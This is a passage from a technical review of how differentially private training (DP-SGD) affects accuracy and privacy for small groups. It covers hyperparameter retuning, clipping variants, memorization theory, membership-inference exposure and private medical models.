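Demelius and colleagues ran significance tests on these results and found that reusing the ordinary settings had significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of the five datasets, Adult and ACS Income. Retuning removed that harm on ACS Income but made no significant difference to it on Adult.

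### A retest on six datasets

Demelius and colleagues then ran their own experiments at ε = 5, dropping the ACS Income dataset and adding two image datasets, CelebA and MNIST. They tried up to 384 combinations of settings: four learning rates, two batch sizes, four numbers of epochs, two activation functions, two optimizers and three clipping limits. For ACS Employment and the two image datasets, they sampled 150 combinations at random. Their model with reused settings used the best of the three clipping limits, which made it a fairer comparison than the one in the earlier study.

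| Data and groups | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reused settings | Accuracy, retuned | Gap, ordinary | Gap, reused settings | Gap, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (men, women) | 85.6% | 84.9% | 85.3% | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| LSAC (men, women) | 85.8% | 82.4% | 83.0% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.9? |
| COMPAS (men, women) | 65.3% | 54.6% | 64.8% | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| ACS Employment (with and without vision difficulty) | 83.3% | 83.2% | 83.3% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
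| CelebA (with and without eyeglasses) | 96.1% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| MNIST (2s, scarce 8s) | 97.8% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 |

The gaps are in percentage points. Demelius and colleagues give a gap of 9.2 points for the retuned LSAC model, but they also say that retuning narrowed the gap, so 9.2 is probably a misprint for 1.92.

With reused settings, DP-SGD significantly widened the accuracy gap on four of the six datasets (Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and MNIST). Retuning raised overall accuracy on all six. It also narrowed the gap on Adult, LSAC and COMPAS, but COMPAS was the only dataset where it removed the harm DP-SGD had added.

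COMPAS is a special case because the private model with reused settings had learned almost nothing. It was right 54.6% of the time, while always predicting no re-arrest would be right about 52% of the time, the share of offenders who were not re-arrested. Retuning fixed the model and eliminated the gap. On Adult, the private model worked reasonably well from the start. The gap grew by only 0.7 points, and retuning reduced it by 0.2 points.

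Retuning improved the model overall but left the gap as wide as before for two small groups, the 7% of CelebA photographs that show eyeglasses and the under 1% of MNIST images that are 8s. Not every small group follows this pattern. In ACS Employment, only 2% of people have a vision difficulty, yet their accuracy gap never widened.

That result depends on the measure. On ACS Employment, reused settings widened the AUC gap from 3.5 to 4.5 points, and retuning reduced it only to 4.3. On Adult, the reverse happened. On LSAC, the only gap that widened was in AUC-PR, a variant of AUC that focuses on positive cases. A study reporting accuracy alone would find no disparate impact on ACS Employment, and one reporting AUC alone would find none on Adult. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues reported AUC, which explains part of the disagreement.

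Demelius and colleagues ran each model five times and made dozens of comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few of the significant results may be due to chance. The large gaps on CelebA and MNIST are too consistent to be explained that way.

Retuning is still worth doing on this evidence. Settings that worked well for ordinary training sometimes produced good private models and sometimes terrible ones, and the accuracy gaps between groups varied just as widely. The gaps varied much less among private models that were accurate overall. Choosing settings for a small gap as well as accuracy would gain little, because the most accurate private models had similar gaps. It would also require knowing each person's group.

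### What tuning costs in privacy

Tuning leaks some information because choosing between models uses the data. Suppose an analyst trains private models with clipping limits of 0.1 and 1, and would usually choose the higher limit only if John Doe's unusual record is in the data. Anyone who learns which limit the analyst chose then learns something about Doe, even though each model has its own privacy guarantee. Reusing settings from non-private training does not avoid this problem, because those settings also come from the data, without any privacy guarantee.

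By simple addition, 384 training runs at ε = 5 have a total privacy loss of 1,920. Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke showed that the total can be far smaller if the analyst draws the number of runs at random and releases only the best result. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues used Papernot and Steinke's theorem to calculate a privacy loss of 2 for the search itself. They added 20 for cross-validation, in which each record helps to train four models at ε = 5, and 5 for the final model, for a total of 27. At ε = 27, Doe's participation can make a result up to about 500 billion times as likely, so the formal guarantee offers essentially no protection.

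The true leakage is probably much lower than these worst-case sums. Demelius and colleagues cite attack experiments that found hardly any leakage from tuning when the attacker had no control over steps such as validation. Their own ε = 5 covers a single training run and excludes tuning. They expect private tuning would have given similar results, since settings that perform about equally well also have similar gaps.

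### Methods that need group labels

If clipping shortens one group's gradients more than another's, an engineer can give each group its own clipping limit. Xu and colleagues do this in an algorithm called DPSGD-F, which uses noisy counts to estimate how heavily clipping affects each group and lets the most affected groups contribute more. One person from the group with the highest limit can then move the sum of gradients by up to that limit, so the noise has to be large enough to hide that person's contribution.

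Esipova and colleagues compared DPSGD-F with ordinary DP-SGD. DPSGD-F raised accuracy on the scarce 8s from 26.3% to 59.3% and hardly changed accuracy on the 2s. On CelebA, it raised accuracy by over 5 points both for people with eyeglasses and for people without them, so the gap barely narrowed. DP-SGD had reduced accuracy by 6.4 points more for people with eyeglasses, and DPSGD-F still reduced it by 6.0 points more.

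Tran and colleagues, whose formula splits the harm of DP-SGD into a clipping part and a noise part, proposed a different remedy. They add fairness penalties to the training objective, with two weights that set their strength, so that the model cannot reach a low loss while one group bears much more of the harm. Their published code handled only tasks with two possible answers and was too slow or too large for images, so Esipova and colleagues could compare it only on the Adult and Dutch census data. On the Dutch data, women's gradients grew much longer under this method than under the others, whereas a fix for clipping should make them shorter.

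Both methods require a group label for every person in the training data. Esipova and colleagues point out that collecting these labels reveals more about people if someone steals the data, and may be illegal. An algorithm that handles people differently by group may also count as unequal treatment, even when it is meant to help.

Using group labels can also do harm when privacy is strong. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) examines programs that fit a statistical model to real records and draw artificial records from it. Fitting a separate model to each group reduced the disparate impact. But with a small privacy budget, it also lowered the quality of the data and put the smaller group at a disadvantage, because similar noise distorts statistics from fewer records more. Separate models also have to estimate the patterns that groups have in common from each group's records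 alone, instead of once from everybody's data.

### One scale for every gradient

Esipova and colleagues wanted a method that needs no group labels. They started from an existing algorithm, DPSGD-Global, which multiplies every gradient by S/Z, where S is the usual clipping limit and Z is a second, much higher limit. With S = 1 and Z = 100, gradients of norm 50 and 2 shrink to norms 0.5 and 0.02, so the first is still 25 times as long as the second. Ordinary clipping would cut both to norm 1.

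DPSGD-Global discards any gradient longer than Z, and small groups often have the longest gradients. The modified version, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, clips those gradients to S instead. It also adjusts Z at every step, using a noisy count of the gradients whose length is near or above it. The count uses so little of the privacy budget that epsilon stays the same to three significant digits.

| Method | Scarce 8s | 2s | With eyeglasses | Without eyeglasses |
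|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 84.3% | 98.0% | 89.7% | 95.8% |
| DP-SGD | 26.3% | 89.0% | 74.0% | 86.5% |
| DPSGD-F | 59.3% | 89.5% | 79.7% | 91.8% |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 65.5% | 92.0% | 84.5% | 94.2% |

These gains are large, and accuracy improved for the larger group too. But Esipova and colleagues used only one set of settings for each method. On digits, the learning rate was 0.01 for DP-SGD and 0.1 for Global-Adapt. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had used a rate of 0.05 and a larger network, and their plain DP-SGD reached 77% on the 8s at a similar epsilon, higher than Global-Adapt's accuracy here. Some of the improvement in the table may therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline.

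The arithmetic of the method is another reason to suspect this. Global-Adapt scales gradients by S/Z, clips any still longer than S to that length, and adds noise in proportion to S. Ordinary DP-SGD with a clipping limit of Z and a learning rate multiplied by S/Z takes the same step. Global-Adapt is therefore DP-SGD with a high clipping limit that changes during training, and its benefit should depend on how well the engineer had already chosen the limit.

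Demelius and colleagues retested it with the same range of settings that they had used for DP-SGD. On Adult, CelebA and ACS Employment, it beat DP-SGD in most combinations. On COMPAS the two mostly tied, and on MNIST it sometimes widened the gap. When they tuned both methods for accuracy, Global-Adapt narrowed the accuracy gap significantly on only two datasets:

- on CelebA, from 9.3 points to 8.0, against 5.4 for ordinary training;
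- on MNIST, from 36.3 points to 25.6, against 8.8 for ordinary training.

Demelius and colleagues conclude that the changed algorithm is not robustly better than DP-SGD but seldom does harm. That is a fair summary of all six datasets, but the algorithm did help on the two where retuning alone had failed. Neither improvement comes close to closing the gap. They also tried no clipping limit above 1 for DP-SGD, so a higher fixed limit might have achieved some of the same gain.

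### A clipping limit that shrinks too far

Adaptive limits like the one in Global-Adapt have a weakness of their own. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, describe the usual rule for changing the limit after each step:

new limit = old limit × exp(η(b − γ))

Here b is the noisy share of gradients that exceed a multiple of the current limit, γ is the engineer's target share, and η sets how fast the limit moves. The limit rises when b is above γ and falls when b is below γ. The problem arises late in training, when the model has learned the majority and most gradients are tiny.

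Suppose a batch contains 90 majority examples, whose gradients have shrunk to a norm of 0.01, and 10 minority examples, whose gradients still have a norm of 10. The target share is 0.5, η is 0.2, and b counts gradients whose norm exceeds the limit itself. The limit starts at 1. Only the minority's gradients, 10% of the batch, exceed it, so each step multiplies it by exp(0.2 × (0.1 − 0.5)), or about 0.92. The limit is below 0.1 after 29 steps and below 0.01 after 58, when the majority's gradients exceed it too and it stops falling.

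Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to set a minimum for the clipping limit. The table compares the batch with no minimum and with a minimum of 0.1, assuming that all gradients within a group point the same way and that the noise multiplier is 1.

| | No clipping | Limit falls to 0.01 | Limit stops at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the 90 majority gradients | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum of the 10 minority gradients | 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
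| Standard deviation of the noise | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Without a lower limit, the majority outweighs the minority by 9 to 1, which matches their shares of the batch, even though the model has little left to learn from the majority. With the lower limit, the two groups have about equal influence. The minority's signal is 10 times the noise in both cases, so the lower limit does not make it any clearer. The majority's signal falls from 90 times the noise to 9 times.

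A small group cannot stop the limit from falling by itself. Global-Adapt's rule for Z amounts to a target of 10% of images exceeding the limit, and the scarce 8s make up only about 1% of the digit images. Even if every 8 exceeded the limit, it would keep falling by nearly 9% a step until enough other digits exceeded it.

Zhao and colleagues tested the lower limit on five datasets: the digits with scarce 8s, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes in ten classes of equal size), CelebA, Adult and the Dutch census data. They tuned every method separately, so poor settings for DP-SGD are a less likely explanation here than in the earlier comparison. For a small image network, accuracy on the worst class was as follows.

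| Data | Epsilon | Fixed limit | Adaptive limit | Adaptive with lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce 8s | 1 | 62.6% | 64.6% | 70.1% |
| Scarce 8s | 2 | 67.7% | 71.5% | 78.2% |
| Scarce 8s | 4 | 72.4% | 64.3% | 78.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 39.4% | 41.1% | 48.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 47.6% | 35.8% | 59.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 41.7% | 40.3% | 54.6% |

The lower limit did best in every row, usually by 6 points or more, without reducing average accuracy across the classes. The plain adaptive limit did worse than a fixed one in three of the six rows, which is consistent with the concern that it shrinks too far. On Fashion-MNIST, the lower limit protects classes that are hard to tell apart, such as shirts, coats and pullovers, rather than classes with few examples. Accuracy on the worst class in that dataset fell as epsilon rose from 2 to 4, even though the noise was smaller. Zhao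 and colleagues think the weaker noise let training concentrate on the easier classes.

Results with a larger network, ResNet-18, were less steady. At ε = 1, it recognized only 11.1% of images in the worst digit class with the lower limit and 3.5% with a fixed one, so neither model was usable. At ε = 2, the figures were 68.9% and 46.6%. On CelebA, where the task was to detect eyeglasses, no other method beat the lower limit for both men and women. On Adult and the Dutch data, the lower limit brought no significant gain over a fixed limit. FairDP, which uses group labels to set both clipping and noise, gave men and women more similar rates of favorable predictions on those two datasets but was much less accurate.

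The method needs no group labels for training, but it adds a setting to tune, which uses up privacy budget. Zhao and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with private tuning, counting the tuning toward the total budget. They compared the lower limit with automatic clipping, which brings all gradients to about the same length and needs no limit. At a total epsilon of 1.7, automatic clipping reached 52.6% on the worst class and the lower limit only 40.2%, because so small a budget allows few trials. At 4.1, enough for the full search, the lower limit did better, with 80.4% against 70.3%. An engineer can avoid the extra search by always setting the lower limit to 0.1, which gave 75.3% on the digits at ε = 2, compared with 78.2% when the limit was tuned.

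All of these label-free methods address only clipping, one of the three sources of disparate impact that Xu and Chen name. A better clipping rule cannot provide the examples or clear features that an underrepresented group lacks, though pretraining and larger datasets may.

### Newer changes to DP-SGD

*INO-SGD* (2026) addresses uneven accuracy under individualized differential privacy, in which people in the same dataset can have different privacy budgets. This matters for small groups if their members ask for stronger protection than others do, because the model would then learn even less from them.

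Other changes may widen the gap. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tests a filter that removes some training examples to reduce the privacy loss that an auditor can detect by attacking the model. The model had to sort colored digits into even and odd. In the most extreme version of the test, 99.5% of the even digits were red and 99.5% of the odd ones were blue, so the few blue even digits and red odd digits formed the minority groups. The filter removed minority examples more often than majority ones, and accuracy on the minority groups fell further. The effect weakened as the colors became more evenly mixed.

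The same study argues that this bias is in some sense built into the goal. An auditor detects privacy loss mainly through examples the model has memorized, and a model is most likely to memorize examples that have few others like them. Any method that leaves the auditor little to find must therefore prevent that memorization, whichever group the examples come from.

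## Why a private learner can miss examples that occur once

Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that, under certain assumptions, a model must memorize some examples to reach the best possible accuracy when many kinds of example occur only once or twice in the training data. Differential privacy limits memorization, so it also limits accuracy on these rare examples. This limit is severe at ε = 1 but nearly disappears at ε = 8, so it explains few of the accuracy gaps in the face, digit and census classifiers, many of which appeared at ε = 4 or higher.

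### Why memorizing one example can pay

Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many kinds of example. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or in flight. Such data usually have a long tail, meaning that a few kinds are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share. He assumes that a model cannot reliably label examples of a kind unless its training data include at least one.

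He defines how strongly a model memorizes an example as

memorization = Pr[right on the example, trained with it] − Pr[right on the example, trained without it]

If models get an example right 95% of the time when it is in the training data and 10% of the time when it is not, its memorization score is 0.85.

Suppose that John Doe is the only man with breast cancer among 10,000 patients in a training set. Men like him may make up about one in 10,000 future patients, or his record may be a clerk's error that no future patient will resemble. One record is not enough to tell which is true. If such men do exist, memorizing the record makes the model right about them. If the record is an error, memorizing it barely reduces accuracy, because hardly anyone will match it. The most accurate model therefore memorizes some useless examples along with the useful ones.

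Feldman also calculated what the model loses by not memorizing. Let α be a kind's share of all data and n the number of training examples. Each kind that appears exactly once, and that the model gets wrong, adds on average

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1− α)ⁿ⁻¹]

to the model's error, where E is an average over the possible shares. This is the expected share of a kind that has turned up exactly once. Feldman's example has 50,000 kinds, 50,000 training examples and a Zipf distribution, in which the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common. There τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000, five times the share of the rarest kind, and about 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally likely labels, a model that does not memorize still guesses a tenth of them correctly, so it loses about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points. The best possible error rate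 here is about 15%.

The loss differs between groups. Feldman compares two groups that each contain 5,000 kinds, one with 50,000 training examples and one with 10,000. With memorization capped at 0.5, the larger group loses 1.5 points and the smaller one loses 3.5. If both groups have 50,000 examples but one contains 25,000 kinds instead of 5,000, that group loses 3.1 points and the other loses 1.5. Even a large group can therefore lose more if its members differ more from one another.

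All these figures depend on the assumption that examples of one kind reveal little about another. Real networks often apply what they learn about one kind of example to others, which makes single examples less important. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later proof that models must memorize single examples, but says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. Memorization may also help more than Feldman's model allows. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that it can help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

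### Thousands of retrained models

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether real image classifiers depend on single examples. The direct test is to remove one training image, retrain, and see which test images the model now gets wrong. But training is partly random, so measuring the effect of each removal would require retraining many models, and doing this for all 50,000 images in a dataset would require millions.

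Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained each model on a random 70% of the images, using 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Any one ImageNet picture was in the training data of about 1,400 models and missing from about 600. The picture's memorization score was the difference between how often these two groups classified it correctly. Its influence on a test image was the difference between how often they classified that test image correctly. This let them use the same models to score every picture in a dataset.

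Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, where the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
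| Test images that depend on only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

On ImageNet, 89% of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts. MNIST had few such pairs because handwritten digits vary little and the training set has thousands of examples of each.

They also removed all the influential training images from CIFAR-100 and retrained the model 100 times. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images that the removed images had influenced, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss. The removed images had helped the model almost only with test images similar to them.

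Pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, and CIFAR-100 contains many such pairs. Memorizing a near-copy of a test image raises a benchmark score without making the model more useful. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence of 0.4 or less, and most of those were similar pictures from different sources.

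In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had memorization scores above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of them strongly influenced a test image. This fits Feldman's argument that a model has to memorize useless examples in order to memorize the useful ones. The test set may also be too small to show some of the benefit, since its 10,000 images cannot include a match for every rare training image.

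### The limit that differential privacy sets

Suppose a model that has never seen a certain kind of example gets it right 10% of the time, as a random guess among ten labels would. Adding one such example to the training data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, ignoring δ. At ε = 1, the model can therefore be right at most 10% × 2.72, or 27% of the time. A second example raises the limit by another factor of e, to 74%. With three examples, the formula gives 201%, so it no longer limits accuracy. At ε = 8, it sets no limit even with one example, since e⁸ is about 2,981. Feldman proves the limit for one example and extends it to several by multiplying ε by the number of examples.

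The same rule applies to wrong answers, and it sets a small minimum error rate where the formula above sets none. Without any examples, the model is wrong 90% of the time, and each example can divide that rate by at most e^ε. The model must therefore still be wrong at least 4.5% of the time with three examples at ε = 1, and at least 0.03% of the time with one example at ε = 8.

DP-SGD is stricter than its stated epsilon suggests. A training run hides one person roughly as well as a single release of a number with Gaussian noise would. For such a release, the highest possible accuracy with k examples is

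Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.1) + kμ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and μ is the most one person can change the number, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With δ = 0.00001, μ is about 0.27 at ε = 1 and 1.67 at ε = 8. The table gives the highest possible accuracy under the general guarantee and under Gaussian noise.

| Examples of the kind | ε = 1, guarantee | ε = 1, Gaussian noise | ε = 8, guarantee | ε = 8, Gaussian noise |
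|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 16% | 99.97% | 65% |
| 2 | 74% | 23% | over 99.99% | 98% |
| 3 | 95.5% | 32% | over 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 11 | over 99.99% | 95% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Strong privacy forces a model to fail on kinds of data with only a few examples. At ε = 8, even the limit calculated from DP-SGD's own noise rules out high accuracy only for kinds that occur once. In the original digit experiment, the private model trained on 500 images of an 8 with a privacy budget (ε) of about 6, so every version of the limit that privacy places on accuracy was nearly 100%. The model still lost 20 points of accuracy on the 8s.

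Zhao and colleagues conclude that group privacy, the rule that multiplies ε by the number of people, cannot explain the accuracy gaps that researchers observe, because its bounds weaken too quickly as a group grows. The gaps more likely come from how DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise, which would explain why retuning and better clipping rules recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Even so, a perfect algorithm might not close the gap at loose privacy budgets. The calculation covers one kind of example at a time, but a model must learn thousands of kinds from the same noisy gradients. Theorists have found problems for which private learning needs arbitrarily more data than ordinary learning.

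### Accuracy, privacy and rare kinds together

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, asked what happens to rare kinds when a private model is also accurate overall. They measure unfairness as the error rate on rare kinds minus the overall error rate. Their theory rests on four assumptions:

- A few common kinds each make up a fixed share of the data, however large the dataset becomes.
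- Rare kinds become more numerous as the dataset grows, so that on average each has at most one example.
- The labels of some kinds reveal nothing about the labels of others.
- The algorithm is reliable on kinds that occur often.

The paper illustrates the theory with a simple private algorithm for a task with two labels. The algorithm flips each training label with probability 47.5%, then gives each kind of example the label that most of its examples now have. This satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.1. For a kind with one example, the algorithm is right 52.5% of the time. With five examples it is right about 55% of the time, and with 1,000 about 94%. Overall accuracy can therefore be high while accuracy on rare kinds stays close to guessing, because the correct label is likely to keep its majority only when a kind has many examples.

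Their most striking theorem covers algorithms with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that never err on a kind occurring more than once. For some data, such an algorithm has an overall error below 2.5% but an error on rare kinds at least 50 percentage points higher. No private algorithm can literally meet the no-error condition when labels are uncertain, because privacy at this strength forces some errors on kinds that occur twice, as the calculation for two examples shows.

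A more general theorem drops this condition. It requires reliability only on kinds that occur more than about 0.69/ε times, and it tolerates some errors there. The gap is then at least

(1 − g)(1 − p) · γ / 3

where g is the chance of guessing a label correctly, p is the rare kinds' total share of the data, and γ rises toward 1 as rare kinds multiply and ε shrinks. With ten equally likely labels and a fifth of the data in rare kinds, the formula guarantees a gap of at most 24 points. The proof depends on showing that a private model often misclassifies kinds with fewer than 0.69/ε examples. Once ε exceeds 0.69, that number is below one, so the argument covers only kinds the model has never seen.

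Sanyal and colleagues also prove that the gap can shrink under extremely strong privacy, because the model then fails on common kinds of examples too. This is consistent with the smile classifier's results at ε = 1.15, where the gap between men and women was narrow but accuracy was much worse for both.

They tested the theory on three real datasets. In CelebA, the models classified celebrity photographs by gender. Eleven other attributes, such as hair color, divided the photographs into up to 2,048 kinds, and a kind counted as rare if the test set had fewer than 40 examples of it. In CIFAR-10, they used Feldman and Zhang's method to find unusual images. On law school records, they trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to show that the effect is not specific to neural networks. Among models with good overall accuracy, stricter privacy widened the gap on all three datasets.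 On CIFAR-10 and the law school data, the gap narrowed again at the smallest epsilons, where the models had learned little.

Rarity alone did not determine which kinds of photograph did worse under private training. When Sanyal and colleagues sorted CelebA by a different set of 11 attributes, the kinds were nearly the same sizes as before, but private training did not widen the accuracy gap for the rare ones. This is probably because the labels in real data are related. If an unusual combination of attributes has little to do with gender, a model can classify it from what it learned on common photographs. Sanyal and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they accept that some real datasets may allow models that are both private and fair.

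### Who is exposed without protection

An engineer could turn off differential privacy and let the model memorize Doe's record. This would help future patients like Doe but put Doe's own privacy at risk, because memorization allows a membership inference attack to reveal that his record was in the training data.

Small groups should be more exposed, for the same reason that their examples are worth memorizing. Suleymanov and colleagues estimate that one record's effect on a model's answers about its group is inversely proportional to the group's size. In a group of 20, each record supplies about a twentieth of the model's information about that group, so its presence is easier to detect than that of a record in a group of 2,000.

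*Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) describes a direct test on CIFAR-10. When all ten classes were the same size, membership inference attacks were less successful on automobiles than on the average class. Attacks on automobiles became more successful as the experimenters reduced the number of automobiles. The study also found that minority groups were more vulnerable in a public set of face photographs.

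Some records can be highly exposed even when the average risk is low, as in work cited by *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020).

Suleymanov and colleagues attacked models trained on ten versions of six real datasets and on one synthetic dataset, and found that the smallest groups were consistently the most exposed. Their method may exaggerate the difference between groups. In two of their three attacks, they set each group's threshold for separating training records from others to the value that worked best on the records under attack. With 25 training records and 25 others, a threshold chosen this way would be right about 58% of the time even if the model leaked nothing, compared with about 51% for 1,000 of each. The smallest group in the synthetic data has only about 50 records in total, and averaging over 20 runs, as they did, does not remove the bias.

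Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, used a method that treats large and small groups alike. They trained 400 models, each on a random subset of the records, and set a separate threshold for every record by comparing the models trained on it with those that were not. A record's risk is twice the attacker's accuracy minus one, so random guessing scores 0 and perfect attacks score 100%. They averaged the risks within each group and subtracted the lowest average from the highest.

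| Data | Risk gap, ordinary training | Risk gap, DP-SGD at ε = 10 | Risk gap, modified DP-SGD at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Adult | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Law school | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| UTKFace | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 |

DP-SGD narrowed the gaps, measured in percentage points, on all four datasets but did not remove them. Under older attacks, which set one threshold for many records, the gaps on MNIST had been slightly wider with DP-SGD than with ordinary training. Yang and colleagues conclude that those attacks underestimate the risk to the most exposed groups.

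The largest gap was on MNIST, where the groups are the ten digits and have similar sizes, so a shortage of examples cannot be its main cause. Yang and colleagues found that the groups with the most influence on the model's updates during training were the most exposed. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* cites a compatible result from medical imaging, where group size only partly explained why some groups were overrepresented among the most exposed patients.

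Yang and colleagues' modified DP-SGD lowers the clipping limit for groups with the most influence on training, whereas DPSGD-F raises it for such groups to narrow the accuracy gap. A group with large gradients can therefore gain accuracy from a higher limit or protection from a lower one, but not both. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues' method reduced overall accuracy from 94.5% to 92.6% and neither worsened nor fixed the accuracy gaps between groups.

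A group can also lose both privacy and accuracy. Suleymanov and colleagues trained private random forests on the COMPAS re-arrest data at intermediate budgets, using five training setups. Attacks on one underrepresented group fell to nearly chance level in only one setup at ε = 3 and in none at ε = 5. That group also lost up to 49 points of accuracy. Other groups stayed protected throughout. Bias in measuring small groups may explain part of the remaining exposure, but it does not explain the loss of accuracy.

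Feldman suggests that an engineer could give small groups a looser privacy budget if the gain in accuracy justifies the extra risk to them. Collecting more records from a small group avoids that trade-off, because the model has more examples to learn from and each person's data has less influence on it.

Google PAIR's *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?* illustrates the problem with models trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, where digits rotated by 90 degrees represent a small group. Models trained without rotated digits never did better than chance on them. When 5% of the training digits were rotated, only models with a lot of data and weak privacy classified rotated digits well. At 10% or 20%, models with stronger privacy could do so with the same total amount of data. Copying the existing rotated digits would not have the same effect, because the copies would increase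 each original's influence on the model and so weaken its privacy.

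## Medical models trained with differential privacy

Hospital data should be a hard test for private training, because many illnesses are rare and a model has few records of them to learn from. Studies have reached opposite conclusions. In 2020, one team found that private models of intensive care patients were close to useless and relied less on the records of Black patients. By 2024, private chest X-ray models came within 0.03 AUC of ordinary ones, with little added harm to any age group or either sex. Larger datasets, pretraining and better training settings explain most of the difference, but nearly all the good results come from chest X-rays.

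### Intensive care records

*Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary training with two settings of DP-SGD on each of several medical tasks. The weak setting had a noise multiplier of 0.1 and a clipping limit of 5, and the strong one had 1 for both. Three tasks used MIMIC-III, a public database covering 21,877 intensive care stays, to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care, stay more than three days, or need vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Another task was to find 14 diseases in 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, using a neural network. The table gives the AUC.

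| Task | Model | Ordinary | Weak setting | Strong setting | Epsilon, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Death | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 2.7 |
| Long stay | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Long stay | Neural network | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| Vasopressors | Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
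| Vasopressors | Neural network | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.7 |
| Chest X-rays | Neural network | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.8 |

Differential privacy reduced performance most in predicting death and diagnosing disease from X-rays. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to the long tails of these data, in which deaths and most diseases are rare. The same strong privacy setting lowered accuracy on MNIST digits by only 5 points.

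In the weak privacy setting, the X-ray model did no better than guessing, even though its epsilon of about 174,000 gave almost no privacy protection. With so loose a budget, a well-trained model should have learned something, so the training settings are probably at fault. The result also doesn't support Suriyakumar and colleagues' conclusion that larger datasets do not help. They drew it because the X-ray collection was their largest medical dataset and did worst, but a model that learned almost nothing is not evidence of what more data would do.

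The intensive care models may also have had little training data. To test how models perform as hospital practice changes, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained them on earlier patients and tested them on later ones. In their example, a model trained on patients from 2006 and tested on those from 2007 learns from only a fraction of the 21,877 stays. They found no correlation between the strength of privacy and how well a model performed under such changes, although theory had suggested that private models would do better.

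### Whose records shaped the predictions

Suriyakumar and colleagues compared Black and white patients in the intensive care data, and men and women in the X-ray data. Differential privacy barely changed the gaps between groups in AUC, in rates of positive predictions, or in rates of correctly identified positive and negative cases. However, the models performed so poorly that small gaps mean little.

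They therefore also measured influence, an estimate of how much a training record raises or lowers the model's error on a particular test patient. A positive value means the record lowers the error. They measured it only for the logistic regression that predicts death, because the method assumes a simple, bowl-shaped loss.

| Influence on predictions for Black patients | Ordinary training | Strong privacy |
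|---|---|---|
| Average of white patients' records | 0.48 (spread 1.39) | −0.40 (spread 4.10) |
| Average of Black patients' records | 0.44 (spread 2.19) | 0.12 (spread 1.45) |
| Most helpful group | Black | White |

The spread is the standard deviation. Suriyakumar and colleagues stress the last row, where white patients replace Black patients as the most helpful group. But under strong privacy, white patients' records did more harm than good on average. Both the helpful and harmful effects of their records grew, and predictions for Black patients came to depend mainly on them. Black patients' records lost about three-quarters of their average benefit.

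Patients who died were also a minority in these data, and the average influence of their records fell from 2.28 to 0.04. This helps explain why the private model was so bad at predicting death.

The evidence about race is suggestive at best, because the spreads are several times as large as the averages and the private model had an AUC of only 0.60. Influence estimates also assume that training has found the parameters with the lowest loss, which noisy training does not do.

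Feldman suggested giving small groups a looser privacy budget. Suriyakumar and colleagues reject this for health care, where some minority patients already distrust medical institutions. They argue that it is unethical to make such patients choose between a prediction that may leak their history, such as a past abortion, and a private prediction of lower quality.

### Chest X-rays from Aachen

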